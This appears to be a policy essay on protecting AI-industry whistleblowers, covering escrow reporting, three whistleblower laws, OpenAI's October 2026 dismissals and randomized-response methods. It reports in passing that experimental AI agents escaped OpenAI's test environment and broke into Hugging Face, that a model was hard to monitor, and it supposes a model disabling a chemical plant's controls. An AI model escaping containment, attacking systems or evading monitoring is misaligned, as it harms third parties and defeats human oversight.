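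OpenAI tells staff that they are always free to go to an outside authority, such as the California attorney general's hotline, without notifying the company first. But it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including "media leaks", as misconduct. Someone who sends an internal document to a newspaper through SecureDrop may therefore be breaking company policy, even though OpenAI's stated policy allows them to take the same concern to New York's portal. The difference matters if the person is identified. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for breaching policies on sensitive information.

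Anthropic's published channel is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on testing and safeguarding powerful models. AIWI noted that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not made public. People can report from a personal device or after leaving the company, using a form run by NAVEX, an outside firm. Reports go by default to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Partners who test Anthropic's models also appear to be eligible to use the channel.

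Other laboratories have been less open. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but had not published it, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. California now requires large developers to give their staff an anonymous internal channel, but staff may not use it much. AIWI reports evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies, and it is campaigning for companies to publish them.

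An employee may not be sure whether they have anything to report. AIWI set up a service called Third Opinion, where they can ask outside experts a question without giving their name or revealing confidential material. An expert might tell them that the worry is misplaced, which is useful to know before they take steps to hide their identity, such as buying a laptop with cash.

### Information escrow

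Anonymity does not address the fear of being the only one to speak. An employee may hold back because a lone complaint is easy to dismiss and whoever goes first takes most of the risk. If five colleagues all reason this way, none of them will report the problem, even though all five would have signed a joint letter.

Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a remedy in *Information Escrows*, a 2012 article in the *Michigan Law Review*. In their leading example, a victim of sexual harassment could deposit a complaint with an intermediary, which would forward it only if someone else complained about the same person.

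Callisto, an American nonprofit, applied the idea to sexual assault on university campuses in 2015. Students could write a dated account, save it and ask for its release if another student named the same attacker. At first, Callisto sent matching reports to the university. It later began referring matches to a counsellor with legal training, who contacts each student separately and explains their options.

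The intermediary can store reports without being able to read them. In the cryptographic design for Callisto that Anjana Rajan and colleagues published in 2018, software on the student's computer turns the attacker's identifier, such as a social media profile, into a secret straight line. Everyone who names the same person gets the same line, but each deposit contains only one point on it. The key that opens the reports is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis.

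Suppose the line is y = 3x + 7. The first student's deposit contains the point (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so it reveals nothing about the key. A second student deposits (5, 22). Only one line passes through both points. Its slope is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and it crosses the y-axis at 13 − 3 × 2 = 7, which is the key, so the counsellor can open both reports. The real system uses enormous numbers, and separate servers help compute the line so that someone who steals the database can't simply try every name.

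### Two deposits at one laboratory

An AI version might work as follows. Ana tests models for dangerous abilities at a laboratory, and Ben prepares the same models for release. Each discovers, without the other knowing, that a manager stopped a biological-weapons test halfway and recorded it as complete.

Ana deposits a report on 3 March. She picks the laboratory, the model and "incomplete safety test" from menus, writes her account and asks the service to release it only if another employee reports the same thing. The service holds the report, and neither the laboratory nor any regulator knows it exists.

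Ben makes his deposit on 20 April and chooses the same three entries. A lawyer working for the service now opens both accounts and calls Ana and Ben separately. If they agree, the lawyer sends a joint report to the attorney general without their names. If Ben had never written, Ana's account would have stayed sealed.

Neither of them had to knowingly go first. Ben's account is also better evidence than a signature on Ana's would have been, because he wrote it without seeing hers. The laboratory would find it harder to blame the report on one resentful employee. Psst, a nonprofit that supports workers in technology and government, already offers a similar service. Workers leave information in an encrypted digital safe, and Psst's lawyers look for others with related concerns.

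### One witness, urgent danger and bad matches

Holding a report until a second person comes forward is a poor rule when few people know about the harm. Suppose each of n witnesses, deciding independently, has a 5% chance of reporting alone but a 30% chance of depositing a report to be held, because a deposit feels much safer. The chance of at least one direct report is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The chance of at least two deposits is 1 − 0.7ⁿ − n × 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹.

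| Witnesses | Someone reports directly | Escrow releases a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 14% | 22% |
| 6 | 26% | 58% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how much escrow's effect depends on the number of witnesses. Escrow more than doubles the chance that the attorney general hears about the test when there are six witnesses, but slightly lowers it when there are two, even though people are six times as willing to use escrow as to report directly. Many of the most serious decisions at an AI company probably have few witnesses. A service could offer both routes, but some people who would have reported directly would then deposit their reports and wait.

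Ana's deposit also sat unread for almost seven weeks. If the laboratory released the model on 1 April, the warning came too late to stop it. She could have told the service to release her account on 25 March whether or not anyone else had written, but then she would have been alone again. Escrow is unsuitable for reporting an imminent danger, and a service ought to tell people so before they deposit anything.

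Matching is harder for AI hazards than for assaults. Callisto's users name a person, and two reports about the same person clearly belong together. But Ben might have described the same decision as "release approved without sign-off", and the software would have found no match. Broader categories would fix that but create false matches. If the only category were "safety testing at this laboratory", somebody else's complaint about an unrelated test of a children's product could trigger the release of Ana's report, leaving her a lone accuser.

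A lawyer who reads every deposit could match them more sensibly, but the deposits would no longer be sealed, so a court could demand them or a hacker could steal them. A compromise is to let software suggest matches and have the lawyer check with both people before the service releases anything. This would also make it harder for a manager to find out whether anyone else has complained by depositing a fake concern, though the manager might still learn something from the lawyer's call.

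The service must also make sure that two deposits come from two people, because one employee could write both. Sending a confirmation link to each person's work email address would be easy, but the message would pass through the laboratory's own mail server. The service would therefore have to check employment some other way, for example by having a lawyer look at a payslip, and the lawyer would then know the reporter's name.

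## Legal rights for reporters whose names may be known

An escrow service that checks payslips has to trust its lawyers with reporters' names. Whistleblower laws are meant to protect people even if the employer knows who reported it, by making retaliation too expensive to be worthwhile.

### The case for being named

An investigator can start from an unsigned tip, but a serious allegation usually needs a witness whom both sides can question. Documents usually need explaining, and an outsider may not know which ones are missing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over an attack in July 2026, when experimental AI agents got out of the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public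 information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An employee willing to testify could tell him what other records exist.

Being named also makes retaliation easier to prove, because a reporter who sues generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report. An engineer who emails a warning to her director on Monday and loses her job on Friday has a dated record of both. If she had used an anonymous hotline, the company could say it didn't know who had complained, and she would have to give up her anonymity to argue otherwise. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a suit in a California court that relies on warnings given openly. The engineer alleges that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok.

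Some reporters can't stay anonymous because their complaints are easy to recognise, as those of Mayo Clinic's head of AI compliance were. A right to sue is more useful to them than a pseudonym.

One weakness of these legal rights is that a court may not award money until years after the dismissal, and an employee has to decide whether to speak without knowing how it will rule.

### Dangers that break no law

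The signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about dangers that no law yet forbids. This gap exists partly because legislators learn of new dangers late. Senator Chris Coons, a sponsor of the federal bill, made this point when he said that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators do (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, the 22 organisations that wrote to the Senate in support of the bill said past disclosures were often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

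Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as their example. It is unclear whether any existing law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and reported it to a government body. Federal civil servants have been protected for decades when they report a "substantial and specific danger". Workers at private companies mostly have to rely on state law, and only a few states, including New York, protect reports of dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

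Reporters also can't easily tell in advance whether something dangerous is illegal. Bonta's suit rests on California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. An engineer who worried about the test environment in June could hardly have known that a prosecutor would later call it a nuisance.

### Three laws compared

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. California's SB 53, a wider law on the most powerful AI models, includes whistleblower rules. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many fields of European law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the AI Act itself.

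| | S. 1792 | SB 53 | EU Directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Current and former employees and independent contractors | All employees for breaches of law, but only "covered employees" for catastrophic risks | Employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer |
| What they can report | AI-related breaches of federal law, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of law, including SB 53 itself, and dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones |
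| To whom | Managers able to act, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Managers able to act, the state attorney general and federal authorities, or any government agency for a breach of law | The employer's channel or a public authority, and the public in some cases |
| Burden of proof | The reporter shows that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove it would have acted anyway | The same | The reporter shows a report and a detriment, and the employer must prove that it had other grounds |
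| Remedy | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Damages, legal costs, court orders and fines of up to $10,000 | Interim relief, compensation and penalties set by each country |
| Status in December 2026 | Not enacted | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 |

Grassley, a Republican, introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee and still appears to be there. In June 2026 he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as essential, and Sayidali and colleagues considered it the best chance of a vote. The amendment becomes law only if the final defence bill includes it. S. 1792 itself lapses when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

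SB 53 is law, but Congress could weaken it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House proposal in June to override state AI laws for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override them. Some supporters of S. 1792 worry that Congress will offer the bill in exchange for overriding state laws. A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) backed the bill but rejected any such deal, because it would give employees the right to report violations while removing the rules they could report on.

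### Who counts as an insider

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the nonprofit Institute for Law & AI, examines the Californian law. Any employee can report a breach of the law, such as a company's misleading statement about its safety measures. But only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear whether this definition includes anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may have to go to court to find out whether she had the right to report it.

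The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. An earlier draft did cover them: one California State Assembly analysis describes protection for "employees and contractors", while a later one mentions only employees and explains that legislators had amended the bill to address opponents' concerns. The San Francisco Public Press found that late changes also weakened other parts of the bill, cutting the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and removing outside audits. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, told the paper he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

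S. 1792 covers contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the person reporting. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that this leaves out many outside evaluators. For example, a laboratory may give an evaluation group early access to a model under an unpaid partnership. Under the bill, the laboratory would not be the employer of a researcher in the group who sees it hide a bad result.

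Gitau and colleagues cite a cautionary precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. According to two senators who wrote its whistleblower provision, the Labor Department read the law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010.

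The EU Directive avoids most of this by protecting people who learn of a breach through almost any kind of work, including staff of a company's contractors. It also covers relatives who could face retaliation at work because of the report. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which LawAI considers a real deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

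### How large a danger has to be

Suppose an engineer believes that a model acting without human direction could disable a chemical plant's controls, seriously injuring 30 people and causing $200 million in damage. SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk, which requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the model could injure two people at each of 100 plants on different days, the total would exceed 50, but the injuries might not count as a single incident. The risk also would not count, at any scale, if a human had told the model to carry out the cyberattack. LawAI notes that New York's general law protects someone who reports a significant danger to even one person.

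The engineer would do better under S. 1792, since 30 serious injuries would probably count as a substantial danger. But the bill protects her report only if she reasonably believes that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete those words, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. A company could reply that it held a meeting and ordered a review, and the engineer would then have to argue that the review was inadequate before anyone considered why she lost her job. The deletion seems sensible, because an employee who warns of a danger before the company has had time to respond badly ought to be the easiest to protect.

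In Europe, she would need to connect the danger to the AI Act. The Directive covers potential breaches and conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, so she would not have to wait for an injury. But legislators have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so companies cannot breach those duties yet. The European law does less than S. 1792 for someone who reports a danger that is still lawful, although it looks the most generous of the three because it covers so many kinds of people.

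### Telling the wrong person

All three laws protect a report only if it goes to an approved recipient. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is not an approved recipient for employees' reports. An employee who reported there, reasonably assuming it was the right office for an AI emergency, could lose the protection she would have had by writing to the attorney general.

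Even the right recipient of a report may be unable to help. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel that gives the reporter monthly updates and the board quarterly reports. Anyone entitled to use it needs only a good-faith belief that there is a problem, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for that belief, a higher standard. Someone could therefore use the channel as intended, be identified through a leak, and have no legal claim for retaliation.

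Neither American text protects a disclosure to the press. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic in public and agreed to appear before New York's City Council, but S. 1792's list of recipients includes neither the public nor city councils. The EU Directive protects public disclosure when the authorities have failed to act within the required time, usually three months. It also protects reporters who go public because they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent, or that going to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little. Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for S. 1792.

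If people must report to a regulator first, the regulator can check a claim before it damages anyone. But an agency that takes up to three months to answer letters is too slow when a laboratory plans to release a dangerous model within days.

### Proving why someone lost a job

Employers rarely put in writing that they are firing someone for reporting. S. 1792 addresses this by using the rules of proof from a federal law that protects aviation workers. If a manager fires an engineer after resenting both her safety warnings and her missed deadlines, the engineer has to show only that the warnings probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then wins only if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for the missed deadlines alone. California uses the same two steps.

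That rule favours employees, though the engineer still has to find some evidence that the warnings played a part in the punishment. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation whenever the punishment comes within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. The EU Directive already presumes retaliation, without a fixed time limit. The Directive's rule helps most when only the employer has the emails that would reveal the motive.

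Under S. 1792, the engineer would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she had earned $300,000 a year and spent a year out of work, double back pay would come to $600,000 plus interest. She might have lost more than that in shares. It is unclear whether the bill would cover the cancellation of equity, and Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that explicitly forbids this. Gitau and colleagues add that the bill does not mention immigration status, though a foreign employee who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

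California fines large developers at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, and a company counts as a large developer only if its revenue is above $500 million. A lawsuit could cost such a company far more. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

### Agreements to stay silent

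A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from revealing an employer's information. Daniel Kokotajlo made such contracts a central issue in American AI policy by refusing to sign a related promise never to criticise OpenAI. S. 1792 provides that no contract can waive its protections and no employer can force a reporter into private arbitration.

Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that broad NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. In finance, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes it illegal for a company to use an agreement that impedes people from reporting to the SEC, even if nobody obeys the agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

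SB 53 prohibits a developer from even entering into a contract that would prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, but it gives less help to engineers who are not covered employees. The law also requires employers to tell staff about their rights, which *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts among the law's merits. Unenforceable NDAs are effective because employees believe they are binding, and a posted notice corrects that mistake at little cost.

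### What employers fear

Companies have legitimate secrets, and some would be dangerous to disclose. A detailed account of how agents escaped from a test environment might help an attacker repeat the escape. A list of a model's training methods could be worth billions to a competitor. An employee who honestly believes that a report is justified may still send too much, or send it to someone with poor security. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes balancing useful disclosures against trade secrets as one of the main difficulties in writing whistleblower laws, and concludes that S. 1792 protects more people than SB 53 while still respecting employers' interests.

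S. 1792 protects company secrets mainly by limiting who can receive reports, since a regulator can learn a secret without publishing it. According to its summary, the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from requests under the state's public records law. The exemption protects the reporter's identity as well as the company's secrets.

Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law. That wording does not easily cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of the dangers covered by S. 1792 without allowing anyone to post model code online.

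Employers also worry about false accusations, and about poor performers who make a report just before an expected dismissal. A reporter who is honestly and reasonably mistaken keeps the protection under all three laws, so a manager may face an investigation over something that never happened. Deliberate lies are not protected, and the EU Directive requires countries to penalise them. Under the aviation rules that S. 1792 borrows, the Labor Department can order someone who files a frivolous retaliation complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

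The company can still dismiss a reporter for unrelated misconduct, though it will need better records than usual. This burdens honest employers, but it is hard to avoid, because a rule that allowed any plausible explanation would also allow dishonest ones.

### Paying for tips

Remedies for retaliation at best restore what the reporter lost, but a reward can make reporting worth the risk to someone who expects to be out of work for years. Besides the SEC's awards, a federal law called the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* attributes nearly $53 billion, around 70% of the civil fraud money that the United States recovered between 1987 and 2023, to whistleblowers' tips. The firm represents whistleblowers, and officials might have discovered some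 of the frauds without them, but even a much smaller sum would be large.

None of the three laws offers rewards, and copying the SEC's scheme would not work well for AI safety. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalty, so reporting a lawful danger would earn nothing. Rewards for reporting violations may also be too small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even the SEC's top rate of 30% would yield at most $300,000, compared with the nearly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose. A single SB 53 violation would also not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require penalties of more than $1 million.

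Rewards that grow with the penalty can also give an employee some reason to wait until the harm is larger before reporting it. A fixed payment for a warning that an agency verifies before any harm occurs would avoid this, but officials would have to decide how much preventing the disaster was worth.

### Researchers with no employer to sue

Employment law does little to help an outside researcher whom a company sues or locks out of its product. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of use can be a fair reason to cut off someone's access, but they worry that a company could use the same terms against a researcher who finds something embarrassing.

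A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue or prosecute people who follow stated rules. The US Justice Department has told its prosecutors since 2022 not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it poorly fits tests of whether a chatbot discriminates or encourages self-harm, because those tests may have nothing to do with security.

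*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. The first is not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. The second is to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by having an independent body approve the researchers or hear appeals. Account protection matters because a company can end most projects by blocking an account, without going to court.

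Gitau and colleagues would amend S. 1792 to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Invited evaluators could then sue. An academic who tests the public version of a chatbot would still depend on the company's goodwill. The EU Directive would not help the academic much either, because it protects people who learn of a breach through their work with the organisation concerned.

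### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. METR published its report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dismissals.

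OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several clear violations of its policies, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It has not published the details. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

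The researchers describe three different explanations for why they lost their jobs. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not finish doing so. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests. In the letter they published on 8 October, the researchers add that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them in his work with other companies. They also deny telling *The Information*, a technology news site, about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was difficult to monitor.

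They wrote their letter after the dismissals, so a retaliation claim would have to rest on an earlier report. In California, a court would first ask whether any of them had told a manager, the attorney general or another approved recipient about a legal violation or a catastrophic risk. METR is not obviously an approved recipient, because it is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. If Korbak raised the same concerns with his own managers, METR's status might not matter. California's general whistleblower law protects reports that employees make as part of their jobs, so his remark about his job would not count against him.

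Korbak and Balesni worked on a serious incident and look like covered employees under SB 53, while Wang's position would depend on her actual duties. The content of any report would matter just as much as employee status. Warning that OpenAI was not following its published safety framework would count as reporting a legal violation, and they would not need to predict 50 casualties. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public would help show that believing this was reasonable, but it would not prove that any of the three believed it or told anyone.

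The court would then consider motive. If the researchers showed that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. For Wang, the important evidence would include her request to the IT department, what she opened after she stopped recruiting, and how OpenAI had treated other employees with leftover access. For Korbak, it would include his instructions for dealing with METR, what he sent, and whether colleagues had shared similar material without punishment. Retaliation would be harder to prove if OpenAI had begun its investigation before any of the three complained.

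S. 1792 could not apply, because it was not law. If it had been, the researchers could have relied on a warning of a substantial and specific danger, without having to identify a legal violation or predict a catastrophe. The dispute would then have been over whether OpenAI had responded appropriately. OpenAI could have pointed to METR's audit as its response, and the researchers might have replied that the company punished the person who was helping METR carry it out. The parties could also have disputed whether disclosures to METR were protected, since the bill covers disclosures to someone "working for the employer" whom the reporter reasonably believes can investigate.

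The EU Directive would help only if one of the reporters worked under the law of a member state. That person would have to connect the report to the AI Act, which mostly does not apply to models that a company is still testing and has not released. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on experimental models. If the report concerned a released model, the reporter would have to show only that they had made a protected report and then lost their job, and OpenAI would have to prove its reasons for the dismissal.

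*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) covers a letter in which 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company. The letter does not bind him. Unless the researchers sue or OpenAI publishes its findings, the company's remaining employees will have to decide whether to report a danger without knowing which conduct led to their colleagues losing their jobs.

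## Giving reporters deniability through randomness

An investigation can expose a reporter even if nobody leaks the name. Suppose Ana, the tester at the AI laboratory, tells the attorney general that a manager stopped a biological-weapons test halfway, and two weeks later investigators ask the laboratory for its test records. If investigators come only when someone complains, their request proves that someone did, even though the laboratory never sees Ana's report. The attorney general could avoid this by not investigating, but then her report would have been pointless.

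Deliberate randomness can give Ana plausible deniability. If investigators sometimes visit when nobody has complained, or a survey records some complaints that nobody made, then what the company observes could well have happened without her report. The drawback is that some visits are wasted and some records are false.

### Warner's spinner

The idea comes from survey research. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) describes a way to ask people questions they would rather not answer truthfully. Each person gets a spinner that points to "A" with a known probability, say 75%, and otherwise to "B". People with the embarrassing trait are in group A, and everyone else is in group B. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" could come from someone in group A whose spinner landed on A, or from someone in group B whose spinner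 landed on B, so the interviewer can't tell which group they belong to.

The interviewer can still work out how common the trait is. If 20% of people have it, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35%. Working backwards from 35%, the interviewer gets (0.35 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) = 20%. But the method needs a larger sample. Warner calculated that if half the population has the trait, a survey with a 75% spinner needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful answers to a direct question.

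Half a century later, *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method. It has a particular weakness in workplaces because the respondent controls the randomness. In one version, workers roll a die, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. A worker who has nothing to report and fears her manager may not want to say "yes" just because of a die. If all such workers say "no" regardless, only those with a real complaint will still say "yes", and they lose their deniability. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that respondents often disobey the instructions in this way.

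### Acting without a complaint

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) argue that when a wrongdoer can threaten the person who makes a report, an investigator whose actions follow reports too closely will stop receiving them.

A manager might tell an engineer that he will fire her if an investigator ever turns up. If investigators come only after complaints, staying silent reduces her risk of being fired from 100% to zero. She keeps quiet, no investigator comes, and the manager loses almost nothing by making the threat because he never has to carry it out.

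Now suppose investigators also visit in 30% of the cases where nobody has complained. If the manager sticks to his threat, silence reduces the engineer's risk of being fired only from 100% to 30%, so she has less reason to keep quiet. The threat also harms the manager, because he has to fire an obedient engineer 30% of the time. Investigators can further weaken the link between complaints and visits by ignoring some complaints, but then some real misconduct goes uninvestigated.

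One objection to garbling is that an engineer who reported nothing could lose her job because of a random visit. Garbling gives a manager less reason to retaliate, but if he retaliates anyway, he is more likely to punish the wrong person.

Boudreau and colleagues derive a two-step plan from this model. An organisation should begin with mild consequences for the people accused and add randomness until workers are willing to complain. It should then make the consequences tougher without changing the randomness. If it began with tough consequences and received few complaints, it couldn't tell whether managers were behaving well or had frightened workers into silence.

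### An experiment in two garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tried the first step with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned workers from two of its plants outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They surveyed 2,245 workers but analyzed responses from only 2,143, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers.

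The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to what they call hard garbling, in which the survey system recorded every "yes" as a "yes" but changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewer explained this beforehand, including that the system would record at least one in every five responses as a "yes". Because the system added the false "yes" answers, frightened workers couldn't weaken one another's deniability by refusing to give them.

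| | Said yes to a direct question | Increase under garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

These increases exclude the complaints that the system generated at random. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are very large partly because so few workers reported either when asked directly. In percentage points, the three increases are about the same size, and for each type of harassment roughly one worker in 22 complained only when they had deniability. Among men, who made up about a fifth of the sample, the largest increase was for reports of threats, which rose by 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for women.

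Interviewers promised everyone confidentiality, so that promise alone was not enough for these workers. The researchers also tried omitting questions about a worker's team and supervisor, which should have made a leak less dangerous. This did not significantly increase complaints, and it stopped the company from learning how many supervisors were involved. Longer small talk about family and hobbies had no significant effect either, although some evidence suggested that both measures helped when combined with garbling.

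The workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so some may not have understood the method. Before the harassment questions, interviewers asked the garbling group two test questions, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. When the researchers counted all of that 8.8%'s answers as "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Interviewers later asked everyone, without garbling, whether their supervisor had obstructed requests for leave. The garbling group was no more likely to report this, which suggests that they were responding to the cover garbling gave them and had not simply come to trust the interviewer more.

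That evidence isn't conclusive, because the script for the garbling group also said the system made it "safe to report an issue". Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance may have had its own effect. They suggest a follow-up that uses the same words but guarantees only one "yes" in every hundred responses.

A bigger difference from whistleblowing is that no supervisor faced any consequences, and senior management received only totals. If complaints could lead to an investigation, supervisors would have more reason to retaliate and workers with a grudge would have more reason to lie. The researchers found no sign that workers with enough schooling to become supervisors were inventing complaints to create a vacancy, but lying in this survey would not have created one. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an article about the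 experiment, suggests mild responses to garbled complaints, such as a training seminar or a more thorough yearly review. Firing a manager would require further investigation.

The researchers estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment under garbling, but only 8% of those teams had a second. They may have missed some, because they surveyed only about seven workers per team in this part of the study. Still, an information escrow service that waited for two complaints about the same supervisor would have released very few complaints.

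### What a recorded complaint proves

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 workers with 20% garbling, and the file shows 248 complaints, or 24.8%. The share of workers who really complained is

(0.248 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.06, or 6%.

Of the 1,000 people, 60 said "yes". The system turned 20% of the other 940 answers into complaints, which added 188 and brought the total to 248. The formula recovers only the number of people who said "yes", so it misses victims who said "no" even with this deniability.

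If the file leaks and a manager finds a "yes" beside a worker's name, the chance that the worker complained is only 60 in 248, about 24%. Garbling protects each reporter less at plants where a larger share of workers complain. If half the workforce had complained, the file would show 600 complaints, 500 of them real, and the chance would be 83%.

A recorded "no" proves that the person did not complain, because the system never changes a "yes". The leaked file would therefore shrink the anonymity set from 1,000 workers to 248. If the manager also knew which 30 people had been on shift that day, he might be left with seven or eight suspects. The company could fix this by having the system change some real complaints to "no", but that would discard complaints that people had taken a risk to make.

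The method of randomizing also affects how accurate the estimate is and how well workers are protected. If the system randomizes separately for each worker, the number of invented complaints varies by chance, and the garbling alone gives the 6% estimate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues instead fixed two answers in every ten as "yes" in advance, whatever the workers said. In the example, this would cut the standard error to about 0.4 points, but it would protect workers less if the answers leaked. If a manager knows that the system fixed exactly two answers in a group of ten and sees three complaints, the manager knows that at least one is real.

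### A number for deniability

Differential privacy makes it possible to say exactly how much cover a procedure gives. Imagine two worlds, R and R′, that are identical except that one report exists in only one of them. A random procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of worlds and every set A of things an observer might see,

Pr[M(R) is in A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(R′) is in A] + δ.

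ε limits how many times more likely the report can make an outcome, and δ allows a small additional increase in probability beyond that limit. The same definition applies to the noise that statisticians add to published tables. If ε is zero, one report can change the probability of anything the observer might see by at most δ.

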